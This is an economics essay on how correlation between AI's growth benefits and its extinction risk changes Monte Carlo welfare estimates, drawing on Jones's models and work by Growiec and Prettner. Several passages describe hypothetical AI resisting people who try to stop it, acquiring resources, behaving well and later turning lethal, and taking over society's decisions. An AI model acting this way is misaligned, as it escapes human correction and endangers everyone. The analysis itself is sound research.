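# Correlation between AI's growth gains and extinction risk in Monte Carlo welfare analysis

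## Growth gains, extinction risk and Monte Carlo analysis

Advanced artificial intelligence may raise economic growth far above its historical rate, but many researchers in the field also give it some chance of killing everyone. Economists have begun to weigh these possibilities as they would for any risky project. They value the good outcome, put a probability on the bad one, and compare the expected welfare of going ahead with that of holding back. Nobody knows the size of the growth gain or the extinction risk with much precision, so analysts often use Monte Carlo analysis, in which they draw both at random thousands or millions of times and average the results. They have to decide whether to draw the two independently or link them, since more capable systems may increase both.

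The extinction probability, p, is the chance that developing advanced AI ends humanity. The value of survival, V, is the welfare of a future with advanced AI in which humanity survives, scaled so that a future without advanced AI has a welfare of 1. The growth gain, G, is V − 1. If extinction counts as zero, developing AI has an expected welfare of (1 − p)V, while not developing it has a welfare of 1. Developing AI is therefore the better choice when p is below 1 − 1/V. If V is 1.25, for example, developing AI is better at any extinction probability below 20%.

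### Where the value of survival comes from

Much of this work starts from a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. The working paper behind that article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), contains two versions of the calculation.

The first version treats AI as a machine that society can run for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year, compared with the US average of about 2% over the past 150 years. Running it also carries a hazard rate δ, which is the chance per year that it ends humanity, given that humanity has survived so far. Humanity survives the whole run with probability e^(−δT), so a hazard of 1% a year over 40 years amounts to a 33% chance of extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones assumes that once society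 picks T, it faces all the risk immediately and, if it survives, immediately gets the higher consumption and keeps it forever.

What the extra consumption is worth depends on how fast its value falls off as people get richer. Jones uses utility with constant relative risk aversion, a standard form in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. With γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption adds as much utility for a rich person as for a poor one. With γ = 2, the same 1% rise adds half as much utility once consumption has doubled. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, relative to death, which has zero utility.

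Jones calibrates ū using the value of a year of life. A common American estimate values a 40-year-old's remaining life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, today's utility therefore equals 6 for every γ.

Society should switch the AI off when the gain from running it for one more year no longer exceeds the danger. The gain is the growth rate, g. The danger is the annual extinction risk, δ, times the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches g/δ. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, this happens when a year of life is worth 10 times consumption.

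Under logarithmic utility, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption has risen by just 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the run lasts 2.4 years and the risk is 2%. Doubling the hazard to 2% a year lowers g/δ to 5, below today's value of life of 6, so society should never run the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up", yet the choice between them changes the recommended run under logarithmic utility from 40 years to none.

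The second version drops the running time. Society either adopts AI permanently or does without it, and adoption carries a one-time extinction risk, p. The economy now grows at 2% a year without AI, so society gets part of the gains even if it doesn't adopt AI.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, a ceiling of 7 minus a shortfall that equals 1 today and shrinks as people get richer. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience (net of births) and half for the 1% of people who die each year. At that rate, the ceiling is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, growth is 2% and the discounted shortfall totals 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With AI, growth is 10% and the shortfall totals 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. Dividing the second total by the first gives a V of 1.051, so the highest acceptable p is 4.9%.

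A singularity, meaning immediate infinite consumption, could at most remove the last 8.3, which would raise the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The ceiling on utility limits the acceptable risk because people who already enjoy 6 out of a possible 7 can gain little compared with what they could lose. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so with it an immediate singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

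### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the discount rate in the γ = 2 example falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of the ceiling rises from 350 to 7/0.015 = 467. After subtracting a shortfall of 8.7, V is 1.41, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption adds less and less utility, whereas extra years of life add utility at the full rate. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

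The table lists the cutoffs from Jones's working paper and the value of G that each implies. In the last two columns, G includes the benefit of longer lives.

| Risk aversion γ | G, 10% growth | Highest acceptable p | G, 10% growth and half the mortality | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 0.54 | 35.0% | 1.34 | 57.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.41 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.9% | 0.36 | 26.5% |

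In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) gave somewhat different cutoffs for the same thought experiment: one in three with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 2% with γ = 2, 0.5% with γ = 3, and one in four with γ = 3 and mortality halved. The pattern is the same, but the drop from γ = 1 to γ = 2 is even steeper. He told the audience that he would never take a one-in-three chance himself, and concluded that his own preferences are not logarithmic. Other people may have logarithmic preferences. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) quotes him on the possibility that the entrepreneurs who design these systems tolerate more risk than the average person.

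The result on longer lives depends on treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. The model treats them as equivalent because each individual faces the same odds either way. Jones concedes that many people do not see the two as symmetric, and that giving extinction extra weight would lower the cutoffs. One reason to distinguish them, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, and extinction removes that insurance.

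Putting more weight on the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what happens to mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate far enough, the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality does not change. If mortality halves, it rises to 91%, because the planner now counts the longer lives of many future people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses instead on the interests of people who already exist, and also finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

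### Drawing the inputs at random

Each cutoff in the table takes the growth rate, the mortality rate and γ as given, but all three are very uncertain. Using a single best guess for each would ignore the range of plausible values. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects tasks that resist automation to delay the large gains. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers about the probability of extinction and found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and means above 10%.

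Monte Carlo analysis accounts for uncertainty in the inputs. The analyst first chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input. For example, the extinction risk p might be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 20%, while V, welfare if humanity survives, might follow from distributions for growth, mortality and γ. A computer then draws one value of each input and calculates expected welfare. If p = 4% and V = 1.2, expected welfare is 0.96 × 1.2 = 1.152, about 15% better than holding back. The computer repeats this many times, and the average over all the draws estimates the expected welfare of developing AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) used ten million draws to study spending on safety. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the sampling error but does not correct errors caused by a badly chosen distribution.

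The evidence may leave an analyst unsure whether the extinction risk p is 1% or 20%, and the random draws represent this uncertainty. Whether extinction occurs at a given p is a separate matter of chance, which the factor (1 − p) accounts for. The simulation therefore does not need to decide at random whether humanity dies in each draw. Doing so would leave the expected result unchanged and make the estimate noisier.

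For a one-time risk with a fixed V, the spread of p does not affect expected welfare, because welfare falls linearly as p rises. A 50-50 chance that p is 0% or 20% gives the same answer as a p of exactly 10%. The spread does matter for annual hazard rates. If a hazard lasts 40 years and is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, the chance of survival is 100% or 45%, which averages 72%. A hazard of exactly 1% a year gives 67%. Averaging hazard rates before computing survival therefore overstates the danger. Converting each drawn hazard into a total p for the period avoids this error.

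When V also varies, the average p and the average V are not enough, even for a one-time risk, because it also matters which values of p and V occur together.

### The same columns, paired differently

A marginal distribution is the distribution of one uncertain quantity on its own. The marginal distribution of p shows how often high risks occur among the draws, but not how much growth accompanies them. Two quantities are positively dependent if they tend to move together and negatively dependent if they tend to move in opposite directions. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other.

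Four draws are enough to show the difference. Suppose the computer draws four values of V and four values of p, and the analyst pairs them in two ways.

| Draw | V | p in pairing A | p in pairing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 24% | 2% |

Both pairings contain the same values of V, averaging 1.5, and the same values of p, averaging 10%, so someone who checked the two marginal distributions separately could not tell the pairings apart. In pairing A, the AI that more than doubles welfare also has a 24% chance of killing everyone, and the safest AI barely improves on life without it. In pairing B, the most productive AI is nearly harmless, and the most dangerous one improves welfare little.

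In the first draw, V is 1.1. If p is 2%, expected welfare is 1.078, and developing AI is better than holding back. If p is 24%, expected welfare is 0.836, and society would do better without the technology.

Covariance measures this pattern. For each draw, the analyst subtracts the average V from V and the average p from p, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all draws. In draw 4 of pairing A, V is 0.7 above its average and p is 0.14 above its average, so the product is 0.098. Over the four draws, the covariance is +0.037 in pairing A and −0.028 in pairing B. Because G is V minus 1, it has the same covariance with p. If V and p were independent, each of the four values of V would occur equally often with each of the four values of p, giving sixteen equally likely combinations and a covariance of zero.

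Jones's model can't represent any of this because it uses one growth rate and one risk at a time, though he remarks in the introduction that the two possibilities "are correlated". A Monte Carlo analyst has to decide whether p should be high, low or unaffected when a draw has high growth. Drawing V and p separately treats them as independent, even if unintentionally.

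## How a link between the two draws changes expected welfare

If the extinction probability and the value of survival are correlated, an analyst who draws them independently gets the wrong expected welfare. The error has an exact formula, and its size depends on how strongly the two are correlated and how uncertain each one is.

### The covariance term

In any one draw, developing AI has an expected welfare of (1 − p)V, which is the same as V − pV. If E stands for the average over all draws, the overall answer is E[V] − E[pV]. Pairing the draws differently leaves E[V] alone but changes E[pV], the average of the products. Covariance captures that change, because multiplying out the deviations in its definition gives Cov(p, V) = E[pV] − E[p]E[V]. Substituting this into the overall answer gives

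E[(1 − p)V] = (1 − E[p])E[V] − Cov(p, V).

Expected welfare is (1 − E[p])E[V] when p and V are independent. Positive dependence lowers it below this value, and negative dependence raises it. Extinction eliminates the welfare people would otherwise have had, so the expected loss is larger when extinction tends to occur in the worlds where AI would have made people much better off.

If growth and extinction risk were independent in the four draws from the previous section, expected welfare would be 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Subtracting the covariances found there gives 1.313 for pairing A and 1.378 for pairing B. Both are far above 1, so in this case the link changes the value of developing AI but not the decision.

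The link affects expected welfare only through the covariance of p and V. Two joint distributions with the same marginals and covariance give the same expected welfare, even if extreme values of p and V often coincide in one and never in the other. The covariance can also be zero when p and V are dependent. For example, if the weakest and strongest AI were both very dangerous and middling AI were safe, high risk would occur with both low and high V, and the two effects could cancel.

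Covariance equals the correlation between p and V multiplied by their standard deviations, which measure how far each typically lies from its average. An analyst who is almost certain about either quantity can therefore ignore the link, however strong it is. Models that use hazard rates need the probability of survival, S, in place of 1 − p, so the formula becomes E[SV] = E[S]E[V] + Cov(S, V). The covariance is added rather than subtracted because a higher S raises expected welfare.

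### A case where the link decides

Example A is close enough to the margin for the link to matter. The extinction probability is equally likely to be 2% or 28%, and the value of survival is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.4. The table lists the four possible combinations and how often each occurs under three assumptions about the link.

| p | V | Expected welfare | Independent | Perfect positive | Perfect negative |
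|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.980 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.372 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 28% | 1.0 | 0.720 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 28% | 1.4 | 1.008 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| **Average** | | | **1.020** | **0.994** | **1.046** |

The average risk is 15% and the average V is 1.2 whether the two draws are independent or linked. If they are independent, developing AI gives 2% more expected welfare than holding back. Under perfect positive dependence, developing AI is slightly worse than holding back, and under perfect negative dependence its advantage is more than double the 2% under independence.

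The formula gives the same numbers. Each p is 0.13 from its average and each V is 0.2 from its average, so the covariance can be at most 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.026 in magnitude. If p and V are independent, developing AI has a margin of 0.020. The margin falls to zero when the correlation reaches 0.020/0.026, or about 0.77. At that correlation, an AI with V = 1.4 has the 28% risk about 88% of the time, compared with 50% under independence.

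This break-even correlation is very sensitive to the average risk, so a small disagreement about that risk can matter as much as a large one about the correlation. If both values of p were one percentage point higher, at 3% and 29%, the margin would shrink to 0.008 and a correlation of 0.31 would be enough to reverse the decision. If both were instead one point lower, the margin would be 0.032, too large for any correlation to reverse the decision.

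### Why the curvature of utility limits the effect

The covariance in the formula is between risk and welfare. Growth affects this covariance only through welfare, so the same link between risk and growth can change expected welfare a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich.

Suppose AI would leave survivors with either 2 or 50 times today's consumption, with equal probability, and consumption would stay at today's level without AI. This example keeps the two risks from example A and Jones's calibration, in which today's utility is 6. With logarithmic utility, survivors have a utility of 6 + log 2 = 6.69 or 6 + log 50 = 9.91. Dividing by 6 gives a V of 1.12 or 1.65. Half the gap between these two values of V is 0.268, and multiplying that by 0.13 gives a largest possible covariance of about 0.035.

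With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so survivors have a utility of 6.5 if consumption is 2 times today's and 6.98 if it is 50 times today's. V is then 1.08 or 1.16, and the largest possible covariance is about 0.005. The same difference in consumption has about a seventh of the effect.

Data on how the value of life rises with income instead suggest less curvature than logarithmic utility. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (the slides are dated 2023 but discuss a 2025 paper by Jones, so the date must be an error), cites estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a life by 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's framework, that percentage equals γ plus one-sixth when a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the estimates imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. But they come from people at existing incomes, and nobody has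 observed how people value life at 50 times today's consumption.

The next table repeats the calculation for a wider range of γ.

| Risk aversion γ | V if consumption doubles | V if it rises 50-fold | Expected welfare if independent | Largest effect of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 3.02 | 1.77 | ±0.123 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.12 | 1.65 | 1.18 | ±0.035 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 0.95 | ±0.005 |
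| 3 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.91 | ±0.001 |

The link has its largest effect when γ is low, but there developing AI is so much the better choice that no link could reverse the decision. At γ = 2 or above, developing AI is the worse choice under any link. The link can reverse the decision only if γ is between about 1.5 and 1.65. For an analyst who is unsure whether γ is 1 or 2, determining γ matters far more in this example than determining the correlation.

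When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even more extreme growth would add little to the covariance. At γ = 2, raising the better outcome from 50 times today's consumption to infinity lifts V only from 1.163 to 1.167. Longer lives can add much more. In Jones's γ = 2 example, V was 1.05 with 10% growth alone and 1.41 if AI also halved the death rate. If those two outcomes were equally likely and carried the risks from example A, the largest possible covariance would be 0.023, more than four times as large as in the consumption example. An analyst who believes in strongly diminishing returns should therefore care more about whether dangerous AI brings medical breakthroughs than about whether it brings fast growth.

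The growth rates that most economists expect would make the effect smaller still. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year. The experts forecast about 4% if AI progressed rapidly, surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Suppose consumption per person would grow 2% a year without AI, and that with AI it would grow indefinitely at either 2.5% or 4%, with equal probability. With the risks from example A and Jones's discount rate of 2%, even a perfect link would change expected welfare by only 0.007 with logarithmic utility and 0.001 with γ = 2. A large covariance from consumption alone requires growth well above these forecasts and fairly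 low risk aversion.

### The simulations of safety spending

The ten million draws in Jones's 2025 paper address a different decision. He takes it as given that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend on making extinction less likely. Spending reduces consumption now but raises the chance of being alive to enjoy the future. At the best level of spending,

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of risk to spending × extinction risk × value of life.

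Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again $10 million, which here is about 180 times annual consumption per person. With a responsiveness of just 0.01 and an extinction risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income on safety.

The full model replaces the fixed responsiveness with diminishing returns. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. Jones chose a central value and a uniform distribution for each main input, so every value in the range is equally likely.

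| Input | Central value | Uniform range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones fixed risk aversion at 2 and put no value on future generations. At the central values, spending a year's GDP would lower the extinction risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year until the risk arrives. Over the ten million draws, the best level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of draws, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.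 When Jones widened the range for the extinction risk to 0–10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with no spending fell to 12.8%.

The paper gives a distribution for each input but no joint distribution. A link between AI's benefits and its risks could still enter through the value of life. Jones justifies the top of its range, $15 million, partly by "some of the benefits of A.I., such as longer lives". If a high value of life reflects a very capable AI, and very capable AI is more dangerous, draws with a high value of life should tend to have a high extinction risk.

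The expected loss per person, in years of consumption, is the extinction risk multiplied by the value of life. This is also roughly what people would pay to eliminate the risk, before discounting and allowing for the years until the risk arrives. If the two inputs are independent, the average loss is 1% × 180 = 1.8 years of consumption. Under perfect positive dependence, both inputs depend on a single number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The risk is 2% × U and the value of life is 90 + 180U. Since U averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3, the average loss is 0.02 × (90/2 + 180/3) = 2.1 years. Under perfect negative dependence, the value of life is 270 − 180U, and the average loss is 1.5 years.

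Positive dependence therefore increases the average loss from extinction, which strengthens the case for safety spending. The same one-sixth increase should not be applied to the 8.1% average, because Jones finds the best spending separately for each draw, as if society knew the risk and the value of life before choosing, and then averages the results. A society that must set one budget before it knows them responds to the average loss instead.

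Solving his model for a smaller set of cases shows how much this difference matters. In these cases, the risk is 0.5% or 1.5%, the value of life is $5 million or $15 million, and the other inputs stay at their central values.

| Link between risk and value of life | Best single budget | Average of the best budgets for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15.8% of GDP | 12.6% of GDP |
| Perfect positive | 18.2% of GDP | 12.5% of GDP |
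| Perfect negative | 12.7% of GDP | 12.7% of GDP |

Positive dependence raises the best single budget by more than two percentage points but barely changes the average of the separate budgets. It always pairs the low risk with the low value of life, where the best budget is only 0.6% of GDP, and the high risk with the high value of life, where the best budget is 24.4%. Diminishing returns keep the higher budget from rising in proportion to the loss. Anyone running a linked version of the full simulation would need to specify a joint distribution for the inputs and choose whether to calculate the best single budget or the average of the separate budgets.

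Some objections to Jones's paper concern inputs that could matter more than the link. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether society values avoiding extinction as highly as the sum of the individual lives at stake. She estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's calibration. If the value of life is a tenth of Jones's figure, the average loss falls from 1.8 years of consumption to 0.18, and the largest effect of the link falls from 0.3 to 0.03. This tenfold change in the loss is much larger than the effect of the link, which still changes the loss by up to a sixth. Chevalier acknowledges that the public may misjudge very small probabilities, so low spending on asteroid defence may be a poor guide to what people value.

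Lashkari asks whether society can choose safety spending separately from how intensively it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. If safety measures slow AI down, they lower p and V together, and a calculation that holds the value of the future fixed overstates their benefit. He also raises the possibility of existential catastrophes that leave people alive, such as an extreme concentration of power. If such a catastrophe leaves a fixed level of welfare D, expected welfare rises by E[p]D but the covariance term stays the same. If D varies between draws, the relevant covariance is between p and V − D, the welfare that the catastrophe destroys.

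He also discusses an objection to averaging itself. People who are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike not knowing the probabilities, may judge a policy by the worst risk they consider plausible. The covariance formula applies only to people willing to average over their uncertainty.

### Growth forecasts that already assume survival

In the formula, V must be the welfare humanity would have in each possible world if it survived, with each world weighted by its probability before anyone knows whether humanity survives. Some forecasts leave out the worlds in which humanity dies. These forecasts already reflect the link, so subtracting the covariance from them counts it twice.

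In slides from August 2025, Jones poses the choice using a growth rate that assumes survival: "If nothing goes wrong, AGI accelerates growth to 10% per year". This assumption is harmless when only one growth rate is possible, because the factor (1 − p) accounts for the chance that something does go wrong. When there are several possible growth rates, assuming survival also changes how likely each one is, because it gives less weight to worlds with a higher risk of extinction.

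Example A under perfect positive dependence shows the effect. The two possible worlds start out equally likely. Humanity survives in 98% of cases if V is 1.0 but in only 72% of cases if V is 1.4, so the more productive AI accounts for 42% of the surviving cases instead of half. The average V among survivors is therefore 1.169, not 1.2. Multiplying by the overall chance of survival gives the right answer:

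P(survival) × E[V given survival] = 0.85 × 1.169 = 0.994.

The lower average of 1.169 already reflects the link, so subtracting the covariance of 0.026 as well counts the link twice and gives an expected welfare of 0.968. This double counting can reverse the decision. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.013 and the correct expected welfare is 1.007, which favours developing AI. Subtracting the covariance again gives 0.994, which is a reason to hold back.

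Forecasters might also include extinction in their forecasts and count it as zero. The table shows the correct calculation for each kind of forecast, using perfect positive dependence in example A.

| What the forecast averages | Forecast of V | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare if humanity survives, over all worlds | 1.200 | 0.85 × 1.200 − 0.026 = 0.994 |
| Welfare in the cases where humanity survives | 1.169 | 0.85 × 1.169 = 0.994 |
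| Welfare in all cases, with extinction as zero | 0.994 | 0.994, with no further adjustment |

It can be hard to tell whether a survey's growth forecasts assume that humanity survives. Karger and colleagues asked for "unconditional (all-things-considered)" forecasts of GDP growth and for forecasts that assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. Strictly, "all things considered" includes the possibility of extinction, but someone asked about GDP in 2050 may think only of futures that still have an economy. The rapid-progress scenario specifies what AI can do but not whether humanity survives. To use such answers in the covariance formula, an analyst needs to ask respondents how likely each level of AI capability is, and then how fast the economy would grow at that level if humanity survived.

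An analyst who has only a forecast that assumes survival can undo that assumption if there is a separate estimate of the risk at each growth rate. Dividing each outcome's probability by the chance of survival in that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, recovers the original probabilities. In example A, 42.4% divided by 0.72 equals 57.6% divided by 0.98, apart from rounding, so the two worlds are equally likely again. The analyst can then draw V from the recovered distribution, pair each draw with its own p, and average (1 − p)V, which includes the covariance exactly once.

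## Should the link be positive or negative?

The covariance formula gives a link's effect on expected welfare once an analyst has chosen the link's sign. The analyst can't estimate that sign from data, because nobody has yet seen an AI multiply economic growth or cause human extinction. Instead, the analyst has to consider what makes V and p vary, and whether those causes move them in the same or opposite directions.

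### Capable systems bring more growth and more danger

An AI that can run a laboratory or a company for months without supervision adds far more to output than one that drafts emails. It could also do far more damage if it pursued the wrong goals, because the same abilities would let it acquire money and computers and resist people who try to stop it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that danger rises with capability in this way, although safety research can reduce it.

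This argument is strongest at the bottom of the range. If progress stalls, AI adds little to growth and is too weak to end humanity, so V is close to 1 and p is close to zero. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a stall, and that otherwise V averages 1.3 and p averages 20%, with no link between them. Expected welfare is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.028. The overall averages are 1.21 for V and 14% for p, so an analyst who drew the two independently would get 0.86 × 1.21 = 1.041. The difference of 0.013 is the covariance created by the possibility of a stall, even though V and p are unrelated when progress continues.

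Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous, because danger also depends on how much a system can do without approval, what it has access to, and how good its safeguards are. A brilliant system that can only answer questions may be safer than a mediocre one that controls a power grid. But access and autonomy also make AI productive, so companies will want to give the most capable systems the most of both. The objection makes the effect of capability on risk harder to estimate, but it gives little reason to think that greater capability reduces risk.

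### Well-aligned systems are safer and more useful

Alignment quality is how reliably an AI pursues what people want from it. A poorly aligned system is more dangerous, and it also adds less to growth because hospitals, banks and governments will limit its use. If systems differ mainly in alignment, the worlds with the highest extinction risk are the ones with the smallest growth gains.

A society's traits can produce the same pattern. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, points out that a world in which people had to avert a nuclear war may be prone to violence, so its future may be worth less than average. By the same reasoning, a society too badly run to control AI may also waste much of the wealth AI creates.

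The weak point of the alignment argument is that "alignment" covers two different qualities. Customers pay for a system that follows instructions and makes few mistakes. Survival depends on whether a much more powerful system would still have acceptable goals once nobody could correct it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) separate the two and do not expect the training methods that reduce unwanted outputs from today's language models to work for the systems they worry about. An AI could do excellent work for years and still be lethal later. In that case, good commercial behaviour would raise V without changing p.

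### One model with both channels

A small model can hold both arguments. Let A be capability and Q alignment quality, each measured from its average, and suppose that

V = average V + bA + cQ

p = average p + eA − fQ.

Here b and c are the effects of capability and alignment on the value of survival, and e and f are the sizes of their effects on the extinction probability. All four are positive. If A and Q are independent, the cross terms average out and

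Cov(p, V) = b·e·Var(A) − c·f·Var(Q).

Var is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The first term is the capability channel and the second is the alignment channel. The link is positive if the first term is larger.

This example uses the averages from example A, 1.2 for V and 15% for p. One unit of capability adds 0.08 to V and 4 percentage points to p, while one unit of alignment adds 0.04 to V and subtracts 5 percentage points from p. The analyst is unsure about both capability and alignment, and each is equally likely to be above or below its average. In the first case, capability is 2 units above or below its average and alignment is 1 unit above or below. In the second case, capability is 1 unit above or below and alignment is 2.

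| Capability | Alignment | V, first case | p, first case | V, second case | p, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 1.40 | 18% | 1.36 | 9% |
| High | Poor | 1.32 | 28% | 1.20 | 29% |
| Low | Good | 1.08 | 2% | 1.20 | 1% |
| Low | Poor | 1.00 | 12% | 1.04 | 21% |

When capability is more uncertain than alignment, the covariance is 0.08 × 0.04 × 4 − 0.04 × 0.05 × 1 = +0.0108, and expected welfare is 1.009. When alignment is more uncertain, the covariance is 0.0032 − 0.0080 = −0.0048, and expected welfare is 1.025. If growth gains and extinction risk were independent, expected welfare would be 1.020 in both cases. Capability and alignment have the same effects in both cases, so two analysts who agree on those effects can still disagree about the sign of the covariance. With these effects, the sign changes when the standard deviation of alignment is about 1.26 times that of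 capability.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale, but the two can still be compared because the units cancel. For each, an analyst can multiply how far uncertainty about it typically moves V by how far it typically moves p. Uncertainty about capability moves V by 0.16 and p by 8 points. Uncertainty about alignment moves V by 0.04 and p by 5 points, which gives a much smaller product.

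A growth forecast for one level of AI progress holds capability roughly fixed, which removes most of the formula's first term. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about alignment, so the link within that level can be negative even if the link across all levels is positive.

Relaxing the model's assumptions can move the sign too:

- **Commercial reliability and long-run safety may be different qualities.** The second term then depends on their covariance in place of Var(Q). In the second case, the link turns positive if the correlation between them is below 0.4.
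- **Stronger systems may be harder to align.** If A and Q are correlated, the covariance gains the term (c·e − b·f)·Cov(A, Q). With the numbers above, c·e − b·f is negative, so a negative correlation between capability and alignment makes the link more positive. In the second case, a perfect negative correlation brings the covariance to exactly zero, because V is then 1.20 in every draw.
- **Alignment may matter more in powerful systems.** Good alignment would then add more to V, and take more off p, when capability is high. If A and Q are independent, this pushes the covariance down.

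Climate economists have faced the same problem. In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) asked whether cutting emissions brings larger benefits in rich futures or poor ones. Their beta is the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions rises when consumption is 1% higher. Uncertainty about productivity makes beta positive, because faster productivity growth raises consumption but also emissions and the damage they cause. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds, and how much harm warming does, makes it negative, because severe damage leaves people poorer in the futures where cutting emissions would have helped most. Sandsmark and Vennemo had earlier varied only the harm from warming and found a negative beta, while Nordhaus found in simulations that the hottest futures were on average richer. Dietz and his colleagues varied ten inputs together in 50,000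 draws of DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Productivity had the largest effect, and beta was close to 1 for horizons of up to about a hundred years. Their method applies to AI better than their result does, because they could base their productivity assumptions on historical growth data, and there is no comparable record for alignment.

### When abundance and extinction follow the same event

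Growiec and Prettner make the capability argument most explicitly. They study transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and describe the future as a series of branches. Such AI may or may not arrive. If it arrives, it may or may not take over society's main decisions. If it takes over, its goals may be misaligned from the start, which leads to doom (extinction or a permanent loss of human control). Even if its goals are aligned at first, the AI may be unable to correct them as circumstances change, which leads to doom later.

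In this scheme, doom and explosive growth both require a takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that as long as people make the important decisions, their slowness holds the economy back. The best future, which they call cornucopia, is therefore one or two forks away from the worst.

They illustrate the forks with made-up probabilities. In a scenario called "Radically Agnostic", every fork is 50-50, so the chance of a takeover is 25%. A takeover leads to doom 75% of the time, which makes p 18.75%. Suppose that V is 2 after a takeover and 1 otherwise, and count doom as zero. V then averages 1.25, so an analyst who drew p and V independently would get an expected welfare of 0.8125 × 1.25 = 1.016, slightly in favour of developing AI. The correct figure is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.875. The difference of 0.14 is the covariance between p and V, and it is more than five times the largest possible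 in example A.

Yet the same scheme can also produce a negative link. The table applies the illustrative values of V to three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance of takeover | Doom after a takeover | Overall p | Chance of cornucopia | Average V if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 25% | 75% | 19% | 6% | 1.08 |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 63% | 76% | 48% | 15% | 1.29 |
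| Grok Will Know Better | 80% | 19% | 15% | 65% | 1.76 |

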